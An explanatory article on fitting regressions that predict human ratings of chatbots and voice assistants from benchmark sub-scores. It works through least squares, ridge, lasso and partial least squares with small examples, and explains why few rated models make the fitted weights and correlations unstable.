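# Predicting human ratings of AI models from benchmark scores, and how the fitted weights can fail

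## Why predict human ratings from benchmark scores?

Developers evaluate AI models mainly by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that software marks, and by asking people to use the models and judge them. Benchmark scores are easy to repeat. Human ratings are a better guide to whether users will like a chatbot or voice assistant, but they take time and money to collect. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the ratings from the scores. They take a few models that have both, fit a regression (a formula that estimates a model's human rating from its benchmark scores), and apply it to a model that nobody has rated yet. This approach dates back at least to PARADISE, a 1997 method for evaluating spoken dialogue systems.

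### Benchmarks, tasks and sub-scores

An item is a single question or problem in a benchmark, such as one recorded sentence to transcribe. Items of the same kind make up a task, and a benchmark contains one or more tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and notes that others say "benchmark".

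When an item has a right answer, the usual score is accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes accuracy as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items, so a model that gets 150 of 200 items right scores 0.75. Results from other tasks need to be converted first. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) ran 18 audio models (models that take in speech, produce it, or both) on 15,964 items from 40 tasks in five benchmarks, and put every result on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. For transcription, they subtracted the error rate from 1. For response time, an instant answer scored 1 and an answer that took five seconds or longer scored 0. For some open-ended answers, a language model gave marks from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

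A sub-score is a model's score on one part of such a collection, from a whole task down to a single item. The same 18 models have 40 sub-scores each if the researcher counts by task and 15,964 if by item. Item-level sub-scores are also much rougher, since each often records one success or failure.

The simplest way to combine sub-scores is a plain average, with weights that the researcher sets in advance. Gan and colleagues use

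$$\text{Score}(m) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar{s}_{m,t}$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and the term under the sum is model *m*'s mean score on the items of task *t*. A task with 64 items and a task with 500 items each count for one fortieth of the total. No human rating plays any part in those weights. A regression replaces them with fitted weights, which it chooses so that the weighted sum of the sub-scores matches the ratings of the models people have already judged.

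### Two kinds of human rating

A human rating is a model's average score from people, and researchers obtain it either from a fixed scale or from votes.

The fixed scale is the more familiar method. In Gan and colleagues' study, each participant talked to one voice assistant for ten minutes, then gave it a mark from 1 to 6. The instructions defined 5 and 6 as exceptional quality, 3 and 4 as typical performance with room for improvement, and 1 and 2 as significant problems. Each model had about 111 conversations, and its rating is the mean of the overall marks.

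Votes come without numbers. On Arena, a public site formerly named Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a person types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. To turn millions of such choices into one score per model, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the site's published ranking software, implements. It assigns every AI model a score *R*, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one model wins a vote against the other:

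$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_a - R_b)/400}}$$

The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fits the model to about 89,000 Arena votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side and dropping votes in which the person found both answers bad. On this scale, two models with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-scoring model odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

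Real gaps at the top are far smaller. In the Arena ranking for 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came 29th with 1,482, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The gap of 45 points, divided by 400, is 0.1125. Ten to the power of minus 0.1125 is about 0.77, and 1 divided by 1.77 is about 0.56. The first model therefore has about a 56% chance of winning a vote against the 29th. Adding 200 points to every model's score would leave every win probability unchanged, so a score of 1,527 is meaningful only relative to other models' scores.

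Some studies mix the two methods. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) paid annotators to compare answers from four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The annotators scored each comparison from 1 (strong preference for the Llama model) to 7 (strong preference for GPT-3.5). Because all four Llama models had the same opponent, averaging the scores puts the models on a common scale without the Bradley-Terry step.

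### What a proxy saves

A proxy is a score that a developer uses in place of human ratings. Developers usually want one because, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, human evaluation is expensive, slow and noisy, while benchmarks are cheap and fast.

Speed and the number of versions to test are probably the stronger reasons to predict human ratings. Training yields many intermediate versions of a model, and each can run with different settings. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy on testing, allows developers to try several unreleased variants before launch, but each variant needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before its score settles. The policy also requires at least one publicly available model in every comparison, so no vote can count towards two unreleased variants. Fifty variants would therefore need at least 50,000 votes. A developer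 who wants a result by the next morning, for a version they may discard within a week, cannot wait for that many votes.

It is not clear how much money benchmarks save compared with human ratings. Gan and colleagues ran 18 models on the full set of tasks, which took about 1,520 hours of graphics-processor time for the open models and 2,400 dollars in fees for the commercial ones. They collected human ratings for seven of the 18 models and paid each participant between 2.75 and 4 dollars, so the 776 conversations cost roughly 2,100 to 3,100 dollars in payments, excluding recruitment fees, staff time and the expense of running seven live voice assistants.

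The raters cost about 300 to 440 dollars per model. Running the benchmark cost about 340 dollars for each of the seven commercial models and took about 140 processor-hours for each of the eleven open ones. A full benchmark of this size therefore saves little money, at least for speech, which takes 10 to 100 times as many tokens (the units of input that a model processes) as text. The savings are large only with a much shorter test. At the same price per item, 100 items would cost about two dollars per commercial model, which is why Gan and colleagues put so much work into choosing small subsets.

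Even with a proxy, evaluators need human ratings to fit the regression and check its predictions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and warns that automation favours whatever is easy for a machine to mark.

### Seven models make seven rows

Most of the trouble with these regressions comes from having too few data points. The regression predicts a model's rating, so each model is one data point. The 776 conversations cover only seven models, so the regression's input table has seven rows. In the table below, the letters stand for task-level sub-scores, and the last two columns hold the figures that Gan and colleagues report.

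| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | … | Task 40 | Plain average of the tasks | Human rating (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | a₁ | a₂ | … | a₄₀ | 0.575 | 4.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | b₁ | b₂ | … | b₄₀ | 0.589 | 4.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | c₁ | c₂ | … | c₄₀ | 0.498 | 4.51 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | d₁ | d₂ | … | d₄₀ | 0.575 | 4.21 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | e₁ | e₂ | … | e₄₀ | 0.507 | 3.98 |
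| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | f₁ | f₂ | … | f₄₀ | 0.466 | 3.69 |
| Ultravox-v0.4-ToolACE-8B | g₁ | g₂ | … | g₄₀ | 0.384 | 3.34 |

All 776 conversations are summarized in the last column as seven ratings. The standard errors of these ratings, which measure how far chance in the choice of conversations might have moved them, run from 0.09 to 0.16 points. Four times as many conversations would roughly halve those errors, but the table would still have only seven rows. The other eleven models in the study have sub-scores but no ratings, so they cannot help fit the weights.

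Columns, by contrast, are easy to add. Giving each item its own column would widen the same table from 40 sub-scores to 15,964 item scores. Schaeffer and colleagues had even fewer rows. Their 2,104 annotators judged 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, but the resulting regression table had only four rows and about 150 columns.

### Judging a prediction

Two measures describe how close predictions come to the real ratings. The prediction error is the difference for one model: a formula that gives Qwen3-Omni 4.5, when people gave it 4.21, is off by 0.29 points. Correlation describes a whole set of models at once. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how nearly two columns of numbers follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 for no linear relation. For predictions *p* and ratings *y*, with bars for their means, the usual (Pearson) version is

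$$r = \frac{\sum_m (p_m - \bar{p})(y_m - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_m (p_m - \bar{p})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (y_m - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The last two columns of the table have a correlation of 0.85. It is below 1 partly because GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni have the same plain average, but people rated them three quarters of a point apart. Correlation doesn't detect constant errors, so if every prediction is exactly one point too high, the correlation is still 1. Such an error may not matter for ranking models, but it does matter for deciding whether a model is good enough to release.

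The choice of models to compute these measures on matters even more. An in-sample prediction is a prediction for a model whose rating was used in the fitting. It tends to look good because the regression weights were fitted to reproduce that rating. A held-out model is a rated model that the researcher leaves out of the fitting and uses only as a test. The researcher can measure the prediction error because the model's rating is known, and that rating had no influence on the weights.

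When only seven models have ratings, researchers commonly use leave-one-model-out cross-validation, because setting three models aside permanently would leave only four for fitting the weights. They remove one model, fit the weights on the other six, predict the missing rating, and repeat this for each model. This gives seven held-out predictions, each from a slightly different set of weights. Schaeffer and colleagues did the same with four models, fitting on three each time. Published results sometimes mix held-out predictions with in-sample ones, which are predictions for models used in the fitting. For example, Gan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 for their best regression, but this is an average over rounds in which six of the seven predictions are in-sample.

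Formulas that fit the same human ratings equally well can predict different ratings for a new model. Suppose three models score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on transcription, each model has the same score on using software tools, and their human ratings are 5, 4 and 3 respectively. The formula "1 plus 5 times the transcription score" reproduces all three ratings, as do "1 plus 5 times the tool score" and any split of the weight between the two. If a fourth model scores 0.8 on transcription and 0.4 on tools, the transcription formula predicts a rating of 5, the tool formula predicts 3, and an even split predicts 4. The first three models' ratings give no reason to prefer any of these predictions.

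Real sub-scores seldom coincide so neatly, but the same problem arises when they do not. With 40 weights and seven ratings, infinitely many weightings almost always fit every rated model exactly, and their predictions for the next model can differ by as much as those of the two formulas above. Anyone who fits such a proxy has to decide which weighting to trust, and on what evidence.

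## How is the regression fitted when there are more scores than models?

Schaeffer and colleagues and Gan and colleagues both fit a linear formula, a weighted sum of the sub-scores plus a constant:

$$\hat{y}_m = b + \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j\, x_{m,j}$$

Here *x* with the subscripts *m* and *j* is model *m*'s sub-score on part *j* of the benchmark, *p* is the number of sub-scores, the *w*'s are the fitted weights, and *b* is the constant, or intercept. The left-hand side is the predicted rating.

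### Least squares and exact fits

The standard way to find the weights is least squares. It picks the values of *b* and *w* that make the total squared error over the *n* rated models as small as possible:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{m=1}^{n}\left(y_m - b - \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j x_{m,j}\right)^2$$

With a hundred rated models and one sub-score, fitting the regression means drawing the best straight line through the points. The line misses most of them, which is useful because the random errors in individual ratings partly cancel out.

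When there are few models, the regression can fit their ratings exactly. A straight line passes through any two points, so one sub-score fits two models exactly. A flat plane passes through any three points that do not lie in a line, so two sub-scores fit three models exactly. With *n* models and *p* sub-scores, there are *n* equations, one per model, and *p* + 1 unknowns (the weights and the constant). Once *p* reaches *n* − 1, there are at least as many unknowns as equations, and an exact solution exists for any list of ratings, provided that *n* − 1 of the sub-scores are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant.

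With six independent tasks, the regression would have seven unknowns, six weights and an intercept, so it would exactly reproduce the ratings of Gan and colleagues' seven voice assistants. It would fit just as exactly if the ratings were shuffled among the assistants or replaced with random numbers. With more than *n* − 1 sub-scores, some of the unknowns can take any value. If all 40 tasks were used, this would be true of 34 of the 41 unknowns.

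### How well noise fits

Fits can look good well before they become exact. The usual measure is R-squared, the share of the spread in the ratings that the formula reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (y_m - \hat{y}_m)^2}{\sum_m (y_m - \bar{y})^2}$$

For a least-squares fit it equals the square of the correlation between the fitted and the real ratings. Suppose now that the sub-scores have nothing to do with the ratings, which are pure noise. On average the fit still gives

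$$E(R^2) = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

*Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, in The Book of Statistical Proofs, proves this for normally distributed noise. The numerator there is *p* − 1 because that *p* includes the constant. Soch (2025), in *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis*, gives the matching variance, and the last column below follows from it.

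| Rated models | Useless sub-scores | Average R-squared | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 19 | 1.00 | 0 |

With seven models and three meaningless sub-scores, the regression reaches an R-squared of at least 0.5 half the time. That is a correlation of about 0.7, which many people would take as a sign that the benchmark works. About one such fit in twenty exceeds 0.9, a correlation of 0.95, according to the full distribution in The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Distribution under null hypothesis*. These figures assume that the researcher chose the sub-scores before seeing the ratings. Searching 40 tasks for the three that fit best will produce a much higher R-squared from the same noise.

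### Three models and two sub-scores

Several formulas fit the ratings of the three models below exactly but predict different ratings for a fourth, as with the transcription and tool scores earlier. The same numbers are used to compare the methods that follow.

| Model | Maths | Chat | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 3.0 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 3.5 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 4.0 |
| D | 90 | 60 | ? |

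From A to B to C each score rises by 10 points and the rating by half a point, so a weight of 0.05 on maths alone fits perfectly: 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.0 for A, and likewise 3.5 and 4.0 for the others. A weight of 0.05 on chat alone, with a constant of 0.5, fits perfectly too. So does a weight of 0.025 on each, with a constant of 0.75. For model D the three formulas give

- maths alone: 1 + 0.05 × 90 = 5.5
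- chat alone: 0.5 + 0.05 × 60 = 3.5
- equal weights: 0.75 + 0.025 × 90 + 0.025 × 60 = 4.5

Any two weights that add up to 0.05 reproduce the ratings of A, B and C exactly. D's chat score equals the average of the rated models and its maths score is 40 points above their average, so its predicted rating is 3.5 plus 40 times the maths weight. For example, weights of −0.05 on maths and 0.10 on chat give D a predicted rating of 1.5.

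In this example the two columns rise in perfect step, so they count as one independent sub-score, and an exact fit is possible only because the ratings happen to rise evenly too. Real columns are usually slightly out of step, so least squares has a unique answer, but hardly a better one. If B scores 61 in chat instead of 60, there are two independent sub-scores for three models, and the only exact fit is the maths formula, which predicts 5.5 for D. If B's rating is then also changed from 3.5 to 3.6, the only exact fit has weights of −0.05 on maths and 0.10 on chat, and the prediction for D drops to 1.5. A tenth of a point is about one standard error for the best-measured ratings in Gan and colleagues' study, so chance in the choice of conversations could easily have produced that drop in the prediction.

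### The minimum-norm solution

One way to break the tie is to take the exact fit with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Maths alone gives 0.05² = 0.0025, and so does chat alone. Equal weights give 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125, the lowest total possible, so this rule puts D at 4.5. Statisticians call the result the minimum-norm solution. *Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) contains a proof that it is unique for every set of data, and the short formula

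$$\hat{w} = X^{\dagger} y$$

in which *X* is the table of sub-scores, *y* the list of ratings and the dagger marks the pseudoinverse, a stand-in for the inverse that exists even when the true inverse does not.

Researchers often get the minimum-norm fit without choosing it, because common least-squares software returns it by default. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, also reaches it if the weights all start at zero, as *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator* (2019) notes. Schaeffer and colleagues call their method overparameterized linear regression, which in practice usually means the minimum-norm fit.

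### Ridge regression

Ridge regression makes the preference for small weights explicit and gives it a strength. It adds a penalty to the squared error:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{m=1}^{n}\left(y_m - b - \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j x_{m,j}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j^2$$

The constant normally carries no penalty. As the statistician Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, explains, one can subtract each column's average from the sub-scores, subtract the average rating from the ratings, and then ignore the constant. On these centred data the answer is

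$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When there are more sub-scores than models, the first matrix in the bracket has no inverse, and this is the algebraic form of the tie. Adding lambda to its diagonal makes it invertible. For any lambda above zero there is exactly one solution, whether or not the sub-scores outnumber the models, a point that *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) also covers.

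In the example, the averages are 50 in maths, 60 in chat and 3.5 for the rating. The centred scores are (−10, −10) for A, (0, 0) for B and (10, 10) for C, and the centred ratings are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. That gives

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 200 & 200 \\ 200 & 200 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

With lambda = 100, the two weights must satisfy 300*w*₁ + 200*w*₂ = 10 and 200*w*₁ + 300*w*₂ = 10, so each is 10/500 = 0.02. Model D scores 40 points above average in maths and exactly average in chat, so its predicted rating is 3.5 + 40 × 0.02 = 4.3.

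The predictions no longer match the ratings exactly. A is predicted at 3.1 and C at 3.9, an error of 0.1 each, so the total squared error is 0.02. The penalty is 100 × (0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.08, which brings the sum to 0.10. The exact fit with equal weights has no error but a penalty of 0.125, and using maths alone gives a penalty of 0.25. Ridge regression allows the small error because it adds less to the sum than the larger weights would.

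A lambda close to zero gives the minimum-norm weights and a prediction of 4.5 for D. When lambda is 400, each weight is 0.0125 and the prediction for D falls to 4.0. As lambda keeps growing, the weights approach zero and the prediction for every model approaches the average rating of 3.5. Gan and colleagues tried nine values of lambda, from 0.0001 to 10,000, and chose one by nested cross-validation, which holds out some of the rated models for testing.

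The penalty makes the predictions more stable. When B's chat score was 61, a change of 0.1 in B's rating moved the least-squares prediction for D from 5.5 to 1.5. With lambda = 100, the same change moves the ridge prediction from 4.30 to 4.32. Hastie explains that ridge regression shrinks the fit more along directions in which the rated models' scores vary less. Here it keeps 80% of the fit along the direction in which maths and chat rise together, where A, B and C are far apart, and about 0.3% along the direction in which maths and chat differ, where the three models hardly vary.

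The ratings of A, B and C are equally compatible with predictions of 5.5, 3.5 and 4.5 for D. The penalty leads to a prediction near 4.5 because it favours small, even weights, not because of any evidence about D. In Hastie's Bayesian reading, using ridge regression amounts to assuming, before seeing any ratings, that all the weights come from the same bell curve centred on zero, with lambda equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of that curve. This assumption is strange for benchmarks on which a higher score is always better, because we would expect most of the weights to be positive.

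The choice also depends on how the scores are recorded. If the researcher records chat out of 10 instead of 100, a given change in chat needs a weight ten times as large, which the penalty discourages. The minimum-norm solution then puts nearly all the weight on maths, and D's prediction rises from 4.5 to about 5.5. Putting all the sub-scores on a common scale, as Gan and colleagues do, fixes this, but the weights still depend on how many items test each skill. Suppose the table has three maths items instead of one, and each model gets the same score on all three. The minimum-norm solution gives each of the four columns the same weight, so maths gets three quarters of the total and D's prediction rises to 5.0. A benchmark collection with many items on one skill therefore gives that skill more weight, regardless of how much people value it.

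### At most n − 1 directions

A second way of writing the ridge solution, the dual form, shows how little a few models can determine. It attaches one number to each rated model instead of one to each sub-score:

$$\hat{w} = X^\top \hat{\alpha}, \qquad \hat{\alpha} = (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

In the first equation, the weight vector is the sum of the rated models' centred score vectors, each multiplied by its alpha. In the example, the alphas are −0.001 for A, 0 for B and 0.001 for C, so the weights are −0.001 × (−10, −10) + 0.001 × (10, 10) = (0.02, 0.02), as before. The dual form also needs much less computation, because for seven models and 15,964 items, the matrix to invert has 49 entries instead of about 255 million.

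Centred score vectors sum to zero, so the last one is minus the sum of the others, and *n* models span at most *n* − 1 independent directions. Seven voice assistants, for example, span at most six, however many items they answer. Ridge regression gives zero weight to every direction perpendicular to these. Hastie notes that if the true weighting has a part outside the span, the estimate misses it whatever the value of lambda.

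Ridge regression gives an odd result for model D. D differs from the average by (40, 0), which is the sum of (20, 20) and (20, −20). A, B and C differ from one another along the direction of the first part, but not along that of the second, which is a higher maths score with a lower chat score. The regression therefore gives the second part no weight and predicts 4.3 for D, the same as for a model with 70 in maths and 80 in chat.

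The same limit can be mistaken for a finding. A table of correlations computed over four models can have at most three non-zero singular values, the number of which counts the table's independent patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues correlated 160 benchmark scores with 55 kinds of human rating over four models, found three non-zero singular values, and read them as a sign of three underlying dimensions of performance.

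Evidence from a related problem suggests that even ridge regression works less well when there are few models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predicted models' full benchmark scores from 50, 100 or 250 of the questions, after fitting on 15 to 50 models. A version of ridge regression that also uses products of pairs of scores generally did best, but its lead over two methods without ridge regression narrowed as the number of models per question fell. The lowest ratio they tested was 0.06 models per question (15 models for 250 questions). Gan and colleagues' regression on 100 items has the same ratio, because each round fits on six models.

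### Lasso and partial least squares

The lasso replaces the squares in the penalty with absolute values:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{m=1}^{n}\left(y_m - b - \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j x_{m,j}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |w_j|$$

Ridge regression penalizes the square of each weight, which is tiny when the weight is small, so it does little to push small weights all the way to zero. The lasso penalizes the absolute value, which pushes at the same rate however small the weight is, so many weights end at exactly zero. This helps when there are thousands of items, because a developer only has to run the ones with non-zero weights. Bowyer and colleagues describe using the lasso this way, raising lambda until the desired number of items remains. According to Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, a unique lasso solution has no more non-zero weights than there are data points. With seven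 models and a constant in the formula, the limit is six items.

When sub-scores are correlated, the lasso tends to keep one of a group and drop the rest, and which one it keeps can be arbitrary. In the A-B-C example, suppose the penalty reduces the total weight from 0.05 to 0.04. Every split of that 0.04 into non-negative weights for maths and chat has the same error and the same penalty, so equally good solutions give predictions for D anywhere from 3.5 to 5.1. Tibshirani gives an example with five data points and ten predictors in which two algorithms solved the same lasso problem, but one dropped a predictor that the other kept.

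Tibshirani also proves that such ties have probability zero when the predictors vary continuously, but they can occur when predictors are discrete, as with items marked right or wrong. Seven models can produce only 128 patterns of right and wrong answers, so if all 15,964 items were marked this way, each pattern would occur about 125 times on average. Hastie points out that ridge regression always gives identical columns identical weights. The elastic net, which mixes the ridge and lasso penalties, keeps some of the lasso's selection while handling correlated columns better.

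Partial least squares takes another route. It first combines all the sub-scores into a single score and then fits a line from that score to the ratings. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, use it to predict people's judgements of AI outputs from a set of automatic metrics. After putting every metric on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they look for the weights of total length 1 whose combined score has the largest squared covariance with the human judgements:

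$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \mathrm{cov}(Xw,\,y)^2, \qquad \hat{y} = \beta\, X w^*$$

The first step gives each column a weight proportional to its covariance with the ratings. The second step fits only the slope beta. In the example, maths and chat have the same covariance with the ratings, so they get equal weights, the line fits exactly, and D comes out at 4.5.

Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares because the metrics may outnumber the data points and are often highly correlated. With a single combined score, each metric's weight takes the sign of its own correlation with the ratings. Two metrics that both correlate positively with the ratings therefore cannot get weights of opposite sign, such as −0.05 on maths and 0.10 on chat. But the weights are still a combination of the rated models' score vectors, so partial least squares, like ridge regression, cannot estimate effects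 along directions in which those models do not differ.

### Why the weights do not measure importance

A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that people care about that benchmark. Ryan and colleagues come close to treating it that way when they turn regression coefficients into percentages of "relative importance" for each metric. Schaeffer and colleagues are more careful. They plot their weights and suggest that benchmarks with consistently large ones are probably more predictive, but decline to draw strong conclusions about individual benchmarks.

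Caution about interpreting individual weights is justified. Tibshirani shows that when predictors outnumber data points, at least one predictor always has a positive weight in one least-squares solution and a negative weight in another. Maths is such a predictor in the example, since its weight can be 0.05 or −0.05 with no change in the fit to A, B and C. Ridge regression gives a single weight, 0.02, but only because of its penalty, and that weight would change if the scores were rescaled or the number of maths items changed. The lasso may give an item a weight of zero only because it used a near-duplicate instead.

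A weighting can predict ratings well without showing what people value. If every developer's models improve at maths and chat together, maths scores will predict ratings among those models even if no user ever asks a maths question. To separate the two, researchers need a rating for a model that is strong in one and weak in the other, such as Model D. If people gave it 3.5, the chat formula would be the only exact fit left, and if they gave it 5.5, the maths formula would be.

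## What did the first studies on chat models find?

The voice-assistant study by Gan and colleagues starts from the hypothesis that people's preferences among text chatbots combine many abilities that benchmarks already measure. The hypothesis comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who reported in February 2025 that, with some exceptions, benchmark scores and human ratings of four models rise and fall together, and a regression can predict the ratings from the scores.

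### Four models, 160 benchmark scores, 55 human ratings

The four models were Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. All four were trained on the same amount of text and went through the same kinds of fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues picked this family because its models were leading openly available chat models that differed little except in size.

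For the human ratings, they wrote single requests ("How do I make minestrone soup?") and had people hold conversations of 3 to 15 turns with the models. At least three paid annotators scored each comparison between a model and GPT-3.5. Sorting these comparisons by topic gave each model 55 ratings, on subjects as narrow as English slang, proofreading and job-search advice. Some topics overlap heavily. For example, "Math", "Mathematical Reasoning" and "Reasoning (math / problem-solving)" are separate entries.

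The 160 benchmark scores overlap too. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accounts for 57 of them. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accounts for four because the researchers scored it in four ways.

They then computed the correlation for each of the 8,800 pairs of a benchmark score and a human rating. Pearson's correlation gave results close to those from Spearman's and Kendall's, which use only rankings. In every broad area of human evaluation, the average benchmark score rose with the average rating. The benchmarks with the highest average correlations included the MMLU tests on nutrition and sociology, several tests of common sense and reading comprehension, and Resisting Correction, which tests whether a model follows an instruction that goes against its usual behavior. ETHOS, a hate-speech test, and most of the university science problems in SciBench had little or no correlation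 with the ratings.

Five kinds of human rating were exceptions. Ratings for safety, "adversarial dishonesty" and "adversarial harmfulness" fell as most benchmark scores rose. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering had no clear relation to most benchmarks, which surprised the researchers because some of their benchmarks consist of open questions. Still, every kind of human rating correlated, positively or negatively, with at least a few benchmarks, which the researchers considered promising for prediction.

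### How often chance produces a high correlation

With only four models, high correlations are common even between unrelated scores. The statistician William Gosset, writing as Student (1908), in *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient*, gave a formula for how often each correlation *r* turns up in samples of *n* when the true correlation is zero:

$$f(r) \propto (1 - r^2)^{(n-4)/2}$$

For *n* = 4 the exponent is zero, so every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely. Half of chance correlations then have an absolute value above 0.5, and one in ten has an absolute value above 0.9. Student had guessed the formula, and he checked it on the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals. He drew 750 samples of four people and paired the heights in each sample with the finger lengths in the next, which removed any real relation. The 750 correlations were spread roughly evenly between −1 and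 1.

The problem shrinks quickly as models are added. These figures follow from the same formula:

| Models | Chance correlations stronger than 0.9 | Strength that chance exceeds one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.6% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.63 |
| 14 | 0.001% | 0.53 |

If 8,800 pairs of scores over four models were unrelated, about 880 would be expected to have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9. Chance alone is therefore enough to put high correlations at the top of a ranking of benchmarks, and to give almost every rating at least one strongly correlated benchmark. Real correlations are also hard to measure with four data points. When Student kept the pairs intact and drew samples of four from a population with a true correlation of 0.66, the sample correlations averaged 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.47.

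The 8,800 correlations are far from 8,800 separate tests, because they all describe the same four models. Chance could therefore explain why most of them were positive more easily than their number suggests, even though unrelated scores should give as many negative correlations as positive ones on average. Suppose nearly every benchmark ranks the four models in one order, and nearly every human rating also ranks them in one order, possibly a different one. Whether most of the correlations are positive then depends on how well those two orders agree. There are 24 ways to rank four models, so two unrelated rankings are identical one time in 24.

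### Size as the common cause

A match between the two rankings is probably not luck in this case, because larger models from one family usually score higher on benchmarks and people usually prefer them. But anything that rises with size will correlate with the human ratings, including the parameter count itself and the electricity each model uses per answer. Schaeffer and colleagues' data therefore cannot distinguish a benchmark that measures what people value from one that only tracks size.

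Correlation also doesn't reflect how large the differences are. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on these models, contains an accidental example. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the four chat models gave truthful and informative answers 57.04%, 62.18%, 67.20% and 64.14% of the time, from smallest to largest. On ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, they produced toxic text 0.00%, 0.00%, 0.02% and 0.01% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.87, so the more truthful models look more toxic, even though their toxicity rates differ by at most 0.02 percentage points.

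The negative correlations for the safety ratings may have a similar cause. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into harmful answers, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor. A third possible explanation is that the four models hardly differed in safety. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's raters found few safety violations at any model size when they judged answers to about 2,000 adversarial requests. If the safety ratings in the later study were also nearly level, small chance differences would determine whether they appeared to rise or fall with size. The fact that three categories had the same sign adds little evidence, because the categories overlap heavily. However, the later study measured preference over GPT-3.5 rather than violations, so its ratings may have differed more between models.

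Separating the effect of size from other factors requires models of equal size. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same 30-billion-parameter base model. They tested the trained models on 20 benchmarks, and people voted between the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. They measured each model's progress on a benchmark as how far its score had moved from the base model's score towards that of a chat version trained by NVIDIA, which developed the base model. The models' median progress over 12 benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their human ratings.

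So the relation doesn't come from size alone. With only ten models, though, a rank correlation of about 0.65 arises by chance one time in twenty, and a 95% interval around 0.73 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The choice of benchmark also mattered much more than it appeared to among the Llama models. Scores on WildBench, where a language model grades answers to real users' requests, had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings. Scores on competition mathematics did not track the ratings, and the model with the best score on the AIME 2026 contest came eighth of ten in the voting.

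Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its model and three more days of training. The changes in benchmark progress and in human ratings had a correlation of −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. This is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it seems, because benchmark scores barely changed, with a median gain of only 2% of the distance to NVIDIA's version.

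### Three dimensions by arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues found three non-zero singular values in their correlation table, each measuring the strength of an independent pattern. They interpreted the dominant pattern as "general ability" and the weaker ones as reflecting safety and tasks that depend on context or specialist knowledge.

Four models could hardly have given any number but three. Computing a Pearson correlation amounts to centring a benchmark's four scores and the four ratings, rescaling each list to length 1, and adding up the products of their entries. The whole table is therefore a product of two smaller ones:

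$$C = A B^\top$$

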